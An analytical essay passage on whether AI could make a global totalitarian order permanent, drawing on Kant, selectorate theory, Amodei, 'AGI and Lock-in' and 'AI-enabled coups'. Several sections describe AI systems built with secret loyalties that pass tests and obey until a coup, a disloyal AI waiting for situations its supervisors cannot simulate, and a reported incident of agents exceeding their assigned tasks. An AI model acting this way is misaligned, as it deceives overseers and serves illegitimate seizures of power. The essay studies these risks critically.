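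Gorbachev's career fits Caplan's account well. He had travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s, and in 1983 he toured farms in Canada. The Soviet ambassador there, Alexander Yakovlev, later became one of the main architects of his reforms. The earlier retreats from terror fit less well. Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, three years before he first visited the United States, and he still believed that communism would outproduce capitalism. He and his colleagues had a more pressing reason to end the terror, since Stalin had killed many senior officials and they might have been next. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, on Econlib, Caplan suggests a domestic cause for Deng's change of heart. The Red Guards, Mao's young militants, had crippled Deng's son, and Caplan thinks this may have shattered Deng's faith in the revolution.

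Both of these motives could arise in a world regime without foreign influence. If the regime's terror reached the families of its own officials, some officials would want to end the terror. The cases are few, but they suggest that the absence of outside states would protect one-party rule more than it would protect mass killing.

North Korea has kept most of its people isolated for over seventy years and has become far poorer than South Korea, so by Caplan's reasoning it should be easy to remove by now. But its nuclear weapons and alliance with China make any attempt extremely dangerous. In his chapter, Caplan says that free neighbours would overwhelm an isolated regime in the long run, but in his 2009 post he says that nuclear weapons and strict security could have preserved Soviet communism forever. These claims are hard to reconcile. If he was right in 2009, a totalitarian state can escape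 the dilemma without conquering anyone, and other countries already protect its subjects less than his chapter implies.

### Kant, Rawls and Somin

Philosophers worried about a world state long before anyone wrote about totalitarianism. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wanted peace to come from a balance between vigorously competing peoples. He feared a despotism that would instead bring peace by weakening everyone, "on the graveyard of freedom". He believed that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally lapse into anarchy. Catherine Lu observes in *World Government* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) that Kant feared both that a world government would be all-powerful and that it would be powerless.

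Kant thought that individual states could improve through gradual reform, so his pessimism about a world state is puzzling. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, explains it by two conditions that a world state would lack, one of which is foreign pressure. Kant wrote in 1786 that "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". A state needs wealth to be powerful, and people won't build up businesses without some freedom, so a ruler who fears his neighbours has to leave his subjects some liberty. Bostrom makes much the same point about competition more than two centuries later.

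The other missing condition is an interested public. Kant relied on citizens to restrain their rulers by criticising them openly. Fang argues that a world government's decisions would seem so abstract and remote that most people would stop paying attention to them, and he cites research showing that political participation falls as communities get larger. Local democracy wouldn't solve this, since people who argue about their town council do little to restrain the government above it.

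Scholars disagree about whether Kant held this view. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, disputes the standard claim that he rejected a world federation, and elsewhere she argues that he objected only to creating a world state by violence. Fang answers that Kant thought most civil societies had begun in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now.

John Rawls relied on the standard reading in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which sets out principles of justice between societies. Following Kant, he held that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. He offered little evidence for this. He did not mean it as a defence of the present order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records that he condemned that order for its extreme injustices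 and crippling poverty. The difference between his two outcomes is crucial to the question of permanence, because a global despotism might last indefinitely, while a fragile empire would give its subjects repeated chances to break away.

Somin, who supports open borders and dislikes nationalism, opposes world government because nobody could leave it. He argues that moving is in some ways a better way to make political choices than voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to learn about the issues. Someone who emigrates does change which government she lives under, so she has good reason to learn about the new one first. States also compete for investors and productive workers, which gives them some incentive to treat both well.

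Somin concedes that a world state might give people more freedom to move by opening borders that are now closed. But many governments restrict movement inside their own territory, and moving to another province doesn't free people from a policy the central government enforces everywhere. His argument is strongest for people who can leave their country, but many of the world's most oppressed people can't, because their own government stops them or no other country will admit them.

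Somin expects a world government to begin as some kind of democracy, and he asks what would happen if it had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. He puts the chance over a century at 37 per cent, but that is the chance that democracy would survive (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of a dictatorship would be about 63 per cent, which strengthens his argument. A world dictatorship would also hold every nuclear weapon, and he points out that it could destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation.

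### Whether an order without rivals would decay

If Kant was right that a universal despotism would lapse into anarchy, its subjects might not need help from outside. He expected this because governing at a distance is difficult. In his day an order from a European capital could take months to reach a colony, and a governor who disliked it could often ignore it. Modern communications have removed the delay, but a distant governor can still disobey, and his superiors may depend on him and his staff to tell them what is happening. This obstacle would shrink if machines rather than people did the reporting and carried out the orders. Fang thinks that technology can largely solve the problem of governing a huge territory but may not persuade people to take part in public debate. If so, a modern world state could become despotic for Kant's reasons and still not fall apart.

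An order without rivals might also decay through inefficiency. Caplan writes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, because warning of a coming disaster looks like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Such mistakes are most dangerous when an enemy can exploit them, so a world regime could make equally bad ones and survive. If Caplan is right about Stalin and Mao, it could also survive the resulting poverty.

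An epidemic or a failed harvest can be dangerous even without an enemy. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are worse than others at foreseeing disasters, but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Stalin, for example, got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy.

Human administrators cause only part of this inefficiency. Officials hide bad news because they fear punishment, whereas a machine might report it. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the usual faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and lack of imagination. However, Caplan also blames the concentration of power, which let the quirks of one man decide the fate of millions. Better subordinates can't correct a ruler who is free to ignore them, so that ruler's bad judgement could still destroy a regime with flawless machines.

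Large empires have also split from within. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, his brothers fought over the succession, and the empire broke into four states although no foreign power was strong enough to break it up. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 along the borders of its republics, whose leaders could turn their own governments against Moscow. A similar split in a world state would restore every check on Bostrom's list, because each fragment would be a rival to the others and a possible refuge from them. Caplan similarly argues that in a world divided among a few totalitarian states, each additional country would increase the risk that one of them would liberalise and make the rest look bad.

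A province can break away only if enough armed force is controlled by someone other than the central government. The Mongol princes, for example, had their own armies. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, key units refused to attack the Russian republic's parliament. A ruler whose weapons needed no soldiers would not face that kind of refusal. But such weapons would offer less protection against a quarrel among leaders. If several people shared control of the weapons, they could divide them and fight each other, much as Genghis Khan's descendants did with his armies.

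## Ruling without the cooperation of the ruled

In 1741, the philosopher David Hume asked why people obey their rulers even though they always outnumber them. He answered in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". People obey because they believe the government serves their interests or has a right to rule. Hume thought this was true even of tyrants. A Roman emperor could drive his ordinary subjects like animals, whatever they thought of him, but he had to win over his guards because he had no second army to make them obey.

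Dean Ball, whose work at the AI company OpenAI is on the concentration of power, quotes this remark by Hume in a 2026 essay that gives his own views, not the company's. Ball inserts the word "popular" before "opinion", which makes Hume sound more democratic than he was. Hume's emperor could rule even if nearly everyone hated him, provided he kept the support of a few thousand armed men.

### The winning coalition

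In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow present a theory based on how many people a ruler has to please. They call everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, or could come to have one, the "selectorate". The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition may be nearly half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate may include millions of party members, but the ruler needs the support of only a few hundred generals, police chiefs and senior officials.

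Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. He can divide it among his winning coalition, or he can build roads and clinics worth $50 to every citizen. If he depends on 1,000 people, each would get $100,000, so they would prefer the money. If he depends on 10 million people, each would get only $10, so the roads and clinics win him more support. With a coalition of 2 million, each member gets $50 of value either way, and the two policies are equally good for him. On this theory, rulers with large coalitions provide public goods because it is the cheapest way to stay in power.

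The size of the selectorate also matters. A supporter who helps a challenger into power can't be sure of keeping his place, because the new ruler can replace him with another member of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can choose from a million people, each supporter has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place under the next ruler. Supporters facing those odds stay loyal for little pay, so the ruler can keep more of the money. The theory therefore predicts that government will be worst, and rulers very secure, where a small coalition is drawn from a large selectorate.

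The statistical evidence for this theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the reported effects of coalition size disappear after properly controlling for how democratic each country is. But even if the theory is right only about incentives, automation is a worry, because machines could shrink the winning coalition by doing the work that makes its members essential.

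### Replacing soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Refusal by soldiers and police has most often decided revolts, as it did in Romania in 1989 and Serbia in 2000. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. He fears a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. Drones would lack the family ties that can lead soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. His main worry about such weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed to use them, even in democracies.

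Secret policing has also needed a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and used even more part-time informers. Each of them had to be paid and might reveal secrets. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and detect disloyal groups as they form.

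Officials and workers can bring down a government without weapons. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor of Germany. The army refused to fight them. But officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's water and electricity. He gave up after four days. If machines had been doing those jobs, the outcome would have depended on who controlled them. Machines controlled by the elected government might have obstructed Kapp even more completely than the officials did.

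Taxpayers come last in this chain because their money pays everyone else in it. Ball argues that states have had to bargain with the people whose work they taxed, and that a state which drew its revenue from data centres wouldn't have to. Oil and foreign aid already spare some rulers from having to tax their people's work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in 2010 that such rulers tend to respond to the threat of revolt by restricting the freedoms that help people organise, whereas rulers who depend on their subjects' labour are more likely to extend them. Amodei similarly thinks that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population.

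Being needed as workers has never been enough to give people power. Caribbean planters depended completely on the labour of slaves but gave them no say in anything, because armed men punished those who refused to work. People can bargain with their labour only if they can withhold it and survive. A ruler with automated police could therefore strip ordinary people of most of their power long before machines could do their jobs.

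Ball adds that none of this requires abolishing elections. People could go on voting after they had lost the means to make a government respect the result. He wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest, but he doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, since that would let any malicious person do great harm.

Amodei also expects AI to change people's opinions. An AI companion that knew somebody for years might be able to talk them into almost any ideology, so a ruler could have his subjects' support without earning it. Rulers would still depend on opinion, as Hume argued, but that dependence would no longer protect their subjects.

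Amodei argues that none of this requires a single world power. Several great powers could each have advanced AI and hold one another in check while repressing their own people, as the three superstates do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He suggests that democracies should arm themselves with AI and keep advanced chips from China, but treat domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as completely off limits. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the model made by Amodei's company, Anthropic, is available through Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. It comments that his products could end up strengthening autocracy at home.

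### Why a dominant institution might be impossible to overthrow

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this reasoning to its limit in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its aims, and will try to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as it can.

Some rebellions involve a regime's essential supporters, who take part or stand aside. Others succeed even though the regime's supporters consistently oppose them. If aligned AI does every essential job, from commanding the army to generating electricity, the regime has no human supporters who could desert it. Strikes and mass resignations also stop working, because the regime doesn't depend on human labor. People can harm it only by acting against it, and it can have far more AI agents watching for such acts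 than there are people to commit them. A serious plot would take many steps, each of which might give it away, and the regime could learn from any plot it nearly missed.

The institution would not have to control everything. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three things that it might need to control:

- **Military capability.** Nobody else may build weapons that could destroy the institution or defences that could hold it off. The institution could keep copies of everything important all over the world, so an attack would have to succeed nearly everywhere at once.
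- **Escape.** Anyone who left for an uncontrolled part of space could build a rival civilisation there. This stops mattering if the institution has already claimed everything within reach.
- **Some ideas, possibly.** Human dictators censor because ideas can turn their supporters against them. A regime with reliable machines could mostly let people say what they liked, unless certain arguments could corrupt the machines or certain inventions could threaten them.

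The last item means that subjects of such a regime might have more freedom of speech than people in many dictatorships today, because nothing they said would make any difference. However, the institution might be much stricter about AI. A loyal system would have difficulty supervising a far more capable disloyal one, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

Most of the conclusion follows from the assumptions. An institution with uncontested dominance over the whole world is already very close to a singleton, so the argument is only about whether it could keep that power. Whether AI systems would stay loyal for centuries is a separate and difficult question. The argument also leaves out quarrels among the institution's leaders, like the one that split the Mongol Empire. It covers only overthrow, so it doesn't rule out change by voting.

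### The price of watching everyone

The most extreme form of surveillance they consider, short of replacing the population altogether, is to give every person a full-time AI watcher of about human ability. They note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, which were then among Nvidia's best AI chips, and that these probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. A year has 8,760 hours, so watching 8 billion people would cost

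$10 × 8,760 × 8 billion ≈ $700 trillion a year.

The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so this is nearly six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion, which is about 6 per cent of world output, or two and a half times what governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

Prices have fallen since 2022, but not by nearly that much. In 2025 the H100, the A100's successor, rented for roughly $2.50 an hour, and about two and a half H100s do the work of eight A100s. One H100 might be enough to match the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate *AGI and Lock-in* relies on, thinks a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second is more likely than not sufficient, and a single H100 performs about that many.

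| Watcher for each person | Cost per hour | Cost per year for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 price | $10 | $700 trillion |
| Equivalent in H100s, 2025 price | $6.30 | $440 trillion |
| One H100, 2025 price | $2.50 | $175 trillion |
| Eight A100s after a hundredfold price fall | $0.10 | $7 trillion |

Even the third row is out of reach for now, because of electricity as well as money. Eight billion H100s running at full power would use about 5.6 terawatts, more than one and a half times the world's average electricity generation. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes about 8 to 26 years. AI could speed this up by improving chip design and making the world much richer.

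But a competent police force would use cheap systems to skim everything and expensive ones to examine whatever looked suspicious, rather than pay for a full-time watcher for everyone. A person speaks perhaps 16,000 words a day. In 2025 companies charged about ten cents for a small language model to read a million tokens (word fragments), so reading everything that everyone on Earth says would cost about $6 billion a year. Recording and transcribing it would cost much more, although people already type many of their conversations into devices. Giving one person in a thousand a full-time watcher would add about $440 billion, at the price of enough H100s to match eight A100s. A small model would miss a lot, and nobody has shown that today's larger models could do a human watcher's job. Still, cost no longer looks like a lasting protection against mass surveillance.

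### Seizing power with few accomplices

A would-be dictator usually needs many accomplices to gain power. A coup, for example, needs some military units to join and others not to intervene. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without this help, even in an established democracy, and describes three ways it might happen.

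A head of government or military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems that obeyed him personally. The leaders of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems they sold to the armed forces. These systems would pass every test and obey the army until the day of the coup. Finally, a few people inside an AI company or a government could have exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill in strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and could use that advantage to build up power gradually.

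The safeguards recommended against these dangers would restore the need for cooperation by ensuring that no single person's orders are enough. AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Independent auditors should check these systems for secret loyalties. Several bodies should have access to the most capable systems, and governments should buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Such rules are much easier to adopt before automation than afterwards, when the people who would have to accept them may already control the machines.

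### What digital surveillance has achieved so far

The best evidence that these tools work comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of local government purchases. After unrest, police and other public security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly within three months, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

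The effect of the purchases on unrest was harder to measure, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects the likelihood of protests regardless of local politics. When the weather favoured unrest, places whose police had already acquired more facial-recognition AI had less of it. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect.

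Police purchases of the technology also seem to spur its further development. Two years after winning their first contract from police in an area with a lot of recent unrest, AI firms had produced about 49 per cent more software, much of it for commercial customers. This suggests that totalitarian states might keep improving the technology they use for control, even if they stagnate in other ways, as Caplan expects.

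These findings are about local incidents, including protests, demands and threats, not about whether the regime survives. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI. They also found that police who bought more AI hired fewer new staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. So far, police who use facial recognition still need people, though with different skills.

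Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) examines how surveillance affects people outside the winning coalition. A dictator who can't tell which citizens oppose him has reason to keep them all fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. If surveillance identifies his opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, and found that local governments then spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This could happen without any change in the winning coalition, because the people outside it had become less dangerous.

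The evidence about whole regimes is weaker. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright report that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. This may be partly because strong, rich governments can afford more technology. They also found that governments which increased digital repression tended to torture and kill more of their opponents, so the new methods were not replacing the old ones.

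Surveillance has worked less well for Iran's government. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that the authorities were using drones, facial recognition and a reporting app to catch women who broke the compulsory headscarf law. Many women kept breaking it, and in December 2024 the government put a harsher version of the law on hold. Although the technology had made offenders easy to find, punishing so many people was still risky. A government that could use machines to punish people might worry less about that risk.

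### New insiders, hackers and false alarms

Rulers have tried before to replace unreliable supporters with ones who had no ties to the population. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt bought thousands of enslaved soldiers, known as mamluks, from the steppes north of the Black Sea. They had no family or tribe in Egypt to divide their loyalty. In 1250, soon after he died, they murdered his heir, and their successors ruled the country for more than 250 years.

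Automated forces would also need technicians to maintain them, update their software and guard the codes that control them. These technicians would be the new insiders, and insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have. Selectorate theory implies that the ruler would have to reward them generously to keep them loyal. If only twenty people in the world can do a job and the ruler needs fifteen of them, each knows that the next ruler will probably need him too, so he risks little by changing sides. But he would have no reason to demand anything for the rest of the population, so a coup by technicians could easily leave everyone else no better off.

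The ruler could try to do without technicians by letting AI systems maintain and supervise one another, but he would then have to trust them completely. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, a reader argues that anyone who seized power this way would make it very easy for disloyal AI to take over in turn, since he couldn't easily use humans to control it. Ball cites the recent Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks without their operators' authorisation. A ruler therefore has to choose between depending on a few people and depending entirely on machines, unless the second assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* is true.

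Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about the danger of hacking. They suggest that some attacks might cause worldwide damage where power is highly centralised but not where it is spread out. A single flaw could disable a million drones that run the same software, or let someone else take control of them, but it couldn't make a million soldiers mutiny. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, broke into police and passport databases and leaked information about officials and informers. This embarrassed the government but didn't bring it down. Some members worked from exile, which a world state would not allow. Amodei also argues that defences against powerful AI will work only for people who have comparably powerful AI themselves, and a dominant institution would make sure that nobody else had it.

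Political philosopher Chris Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, is pessimistic about evading surveillance. People who resist must find one another and plan, and he expects AI to read their conversations as they happen and send the police. He thinks it could even stop people from hiding a regime's victims, as some did in Nazi Germany, because extra people in a basement would change a building's heating and electricity data. One of his readers replies that such systems will be fragile and easy to sabotage. The reader also describes an underground comic that resistance groups passed around in Alfredo Stroessner's Paraguay, written in an invented alien language that the authorities couldn't read. A modern AI might well decipher the comic but would have more trouble with a code that people agreed on in person and never wrote down.

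Surveillance can also mistake loyal subjects for plotters. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is plotting against a world government, and that its surveillance system is right 99 per cent of the time about plotters and loyal subjects alike. Among 8 billion people there are 800,000 plotters, and the system flags 792,000 of them. It also flags about 80 million loyal subjects, so only about 1 in 100 of the people flagged is a plotter. The government could investigate further, but that would take more work. If it punished everyone flagged instead, loyalty would no longer guarantee safety, and people would have less reason to stay loyal.

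Repression can also distort the information that surveillance depends on. Frightened people hide what they think, so an AI trained on their words learns mostly from pretence. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with Chinese censorship data in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He found that AI was less accurate at identifying material to censor where there had been more censorship and repression, and that its performance dropped further in a crisis, when people began to say what they thought. Collecting more of the same data didn't solve the problem. Data from freer countries, where people still spoke openly, did help, but a world regime would have no such countries to learn from.

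## Keeping the same aims in force beyond a human lifetime

In medieval England, rich people left land to fund chantries, foundations that paid priests to say mass for the donors' souls forever. In 1547 a Protestant government declared the chantries superstitious and took their property. The donors could not choose what later generations would believe, and the institutions they left behind could not survive a government with different aims.

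According to MacAskill's Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, the same three limits have kept people in the past from controlling the distant future, and new technology could remove all of them. These limits apply even to a ruler whom nobody can overthrow. Regimes usually survive a ruler's death, but after several successions their aims may be quite different, as the Soviet Union's were under Gorbachev. A regime that intended to oppress people for thousands of years would have to prevent value drift, which is unintended change over time in the goals of a person, an institution or an AI system.

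### Rulers who don't age

The simplest way to keep a ruler's aims in force is to keep the ruler alive. MacAskill thinks AI could speed up research so much that scientists find a way to stop ageing, which no existing treatment does.

An ageless ruler could still die in an accident or be assassinated. A 25-year-old in Britain has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying within a year. Someone who stayed at that level of risk forever would have an even chance of living another 1,400 years. Bodyguards and better medicine might extend this a good deal, but one person would still be unlikely to survive for a million years.

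The ruler could also change his mind. *AGI and Lock-in* lists physical conditions such as hunger, growing older, pressure from others, and new information or arguments among the things that alter people's goals. A cure for ageing would remove only one of these, and absolute power would remove much of the pressure from others, but a ruler could still learn things and think about them. Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, recorded in inscriptions that he felt remorse for the slaughter in his conquest of Kalinga. He renounced wars of conquest, although no rival or rebel forced him to.

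Longer life would also give rulers a new reason to want their regimes to be permanent. A dictator who expects to die in twenty years loses little if his regime collapses in fifty, unless he cares about his ideology or his heirs. MacAskill points out that a dictator who expected to be alive then would want the regime to survive out of self-interest alone.

### Copied minds

A ruler might also survive as software. Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its activity and think as its owner did. Nobody has done this for a human being. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and even a complete wiring diagram leaves out much of what a working brain does. An AI trained to imitate the ruler might be easier to build, though it might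 copy his manner better than his judgement.

MacAskill imagines Stalin doing either of these things in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo (the Soviet Union's highest committee), the police and the army with copies of himself. All the essential supporters he still needed would then have been his copies. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

However, *AGI and Lock-in* notes that many human aims refer to the person who has them. Stalin presumably wanted to rule the Soviet Union himself, not to have somebody just like him rule it. Every copy of him would want to rule, and only one could. Copies serving together in the Politburo would all be suspicious and remember scheming their way past every rival. They would also have different experiences from their first day, which could slowly change what they wanted.

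Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest altering emulations so that they care more about a common goal and drift less, or keeping them under tight institutional control. But an emulation that engineers have altered heavily enough is a new kind of AI system serving the ruler's aims. The three think designing such a system from scratch would give more control over its goals, and they expect this to become possible sooner.

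### A constitution that machines enforce

Forethought describes how a dominant power could use such systems to make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI the means to do so. The AGI could run the country directly, or every military and police machine could obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the AGI for a ruling. Those machines would also stop anyone from building armed machines that did not obey it.

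The power would store copies in many places of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves. As the working systems learned and changed, the power would occasionally restart the original to check that those systems still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

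The constitution could require almost anything. *AGI and Lock-in* gives as examples democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted. It could equally deny a tenth of humanity any legal rights. The scheme wouldn't have to start with a singleton. One country could adopt it at home, or two rivals could build machines to enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do.

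Storing a mind has a great advantage over storing a text, which records very little of what its author thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about embryo research. A stored mind could answer questions nobody had foreseen, as long as it survived intact and still had the same goal after learning about the case.

### The arithmetic of error correction

Survival is the easier part. Suppose that an order keeps five copies of its constitutional AGI, and that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, whatever happens to the others. Once a year, machines compare the five and overwrite any copy that differs from the majority. The order then loses its constitution only if at least three copies go wrong in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three failures is

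10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098.

Four or five failures in one year are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the total risk. The order would therefore fail about once in 100,000 years on average, compared with once a century for a single copy. Each extra pair of copies makes failure much rarer.

| Number of copies | Average time until a majority fails in one year | Chance of this within a million years |
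|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | Practically certain |
| 3 | 3,400 years | Practically certain |
| 5 | 100,000 years | Practically certain |
| 9 | 82 million years | About 1 per cent |
| 15 | 1.7 trillion years | About 1 in 1.7 million |

Engineers have codes that give the same protection with much less storage. They can also protect calculations by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The number of repetitions each step needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation a thousand times as long needs only slightly more repetitions per step.

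All these figures depend on the copies failing independently. A faulty software update, a hidden design flaw, a skilled hacker or an order from a corrupt official could change all fifteen at once. If the chance of such an event is one in a million each year, there is a 63 per cent chance of it happening at least once in a million years, and adding a thousand more copies wouldn't reduce that chance.

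*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that copies can fairly be assumed to fail independently only when the cause is a small hardware fault. Keeping the copies far apart protects them against larger accidents, such as earthquakes, but not against problems that reach every site through the network or shared technicians. The yearly comparison could also cause such a problem, because a fault in the system that overwrites bad copies could make it overwrite good ones instead.

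### Storing a goal and acting on it

Since 1868, the Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution has guaranteed everyone "the equal protection of the laws". In 1896 the Supreme Court ruled that this allowed separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. In 1954, with the clause's wording unchanged, it ruled that separate schools were unconstitutional. Error correction can preserve the wording of a goal and make a program run correctly, but the program may still reach a new conclusion about what the goal requires.

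An AGI that enforced a constitution would have to keep learning, since it would meet new technologies and new ways of breaking the rules. If its goal were a separate part of the program, such as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, it might learn a great deal without the goal changing. Human values, by contrast, are a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so experience can shift them without anyone intending it. If an AGI's values are like this, learning could change them too.

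A goal can also stay the same while the concepts in it change meaning. Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper that *AGI and Lock-in* cites. Suppose a constitution gives each person one vote, and a politician then makes a thousand copies of her mind. If every copy counts as a person, she can win a local election by herself, but if the copies don't count, a thousand beings who think just as she does can't vote. The framers never had to decide whether copies count, because each person in their day had only one body.

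An oppressive constitution would have the same difficulty. A law that reserved all land for the founders' descendants might become meaningless after enough generations of intermarriage, because nearly everybody would be a descendant.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose handling such cases by consulting an unchanged copy of the founding AGI. The institution would start up the copy, tell it what it needed to know about the dispute, and let it decide. Each dispute would go to a fresh copy, which would have had no earlier chance to drift.

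The briefing is the weak point, because a mind from the founding might have to learn a great deal before it could understand a dispute about copied voters, and whoever chose the facts could influence the verdict. The institution could therefore brief several copies in different ways, let some of them decide what others should hear, and have them all discuss the case. If the verdict depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, something would have gone wrong. The institution could also give a less informed copy a fair summary of a better informed copy's conclusion. If the less informed copy was sure that the conclusion broke a rule it never wanted broken, that would be a sign of drift.

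An objection from Madison's ghost might also be a sign of moral progress, and the test can't distinguish progress from drift. Madison owned slaves all his life. His ghost, still holding the views he had in 1787, might object to much of what the Constitution now requires, while a Madison who had read two centuries of history might not. *AGI and Lock-in* says that what counts as drift depends on the goal. A ruler who wanted his aims to stay exactly as they were would judge changes by his original views, as the ghost does.

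Some arguments might unsettle every copy that heard them. A very cautious institution could choose a safe but imperfect response to such an argument, then build simple AI systems to recognise it and stop it from spreading. It could also ban philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar cases arose. Even an incoherent set of values could last under those conditions, because nobody would follow the reasoning that revealed the incoherence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even under complete stagnation.

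### Supervising the working systems

Consulting the original about every decision would be far too slow, so systems that had learned on the job would do most of the work. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends resetting these systems often and giving important tasks to several of them independently. Systems that had changed little would supervise those that had changed more, testing them in simulated crises and examining their internal workings for signs of a new goal. Supervision would be easiest if the institution never built anything more capable than the supervisors. But some situations are too long or complicated to simulate, and a disloyal system could wait for one of those before acting.

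The supervisors could each rely on their own understanding of the goal or all defer to a central interpreter. If they relied on their own understanding, supervisors in distant parts of the institution might come to pursue slightly different goals and end up in conflict. A central interpreter would avoid this but could mislead everyone if it became corrupted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman lean towards central interpretation for complex goals, perhaps with several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all unwanted internal drift, though they admit they have no argument that rules out every possible source.

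### Designing the next generation

The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and are replaced, rather than because they change their minds. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of moral progress. If so, a society that could choose its children's values would lose one of its main sources of change, even without a dictator. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people may eventually be able to do the same for their biological children. A dictator could design subjects who approved of him, so he wouldn't need to watch them.

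Genetically fixing the political and moral attitudes of biological children looks very difficult, because these attitudes depend on many genes, each with a tiny effect, and on everything that happens to a person afterwards. Education is the older method, and it works to some extent. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, years after reunification, East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. But they expected the difference to disappear within one or two generations. A regime that relied on education would have to keep teaching its views, and it would need every new generation of teachers to hold them.

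Makers of AI systems might be able to specify values more exactly. But if each generation of systems designed the next to resemble itself, small errors could build up, as they do when scribes copy each manuscript from the previous copy. Designing every generation from the founders' specification would avoid this.

The designers would have to want to keep the same aims. Parents often hope that their children will be better people than they are, and many small improvements could take a society far from its founders' aims. Something would have to hold the designers to the original specification, and the obvious candidate is a machine-enforced constitution.

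### Fixing one's own preferences

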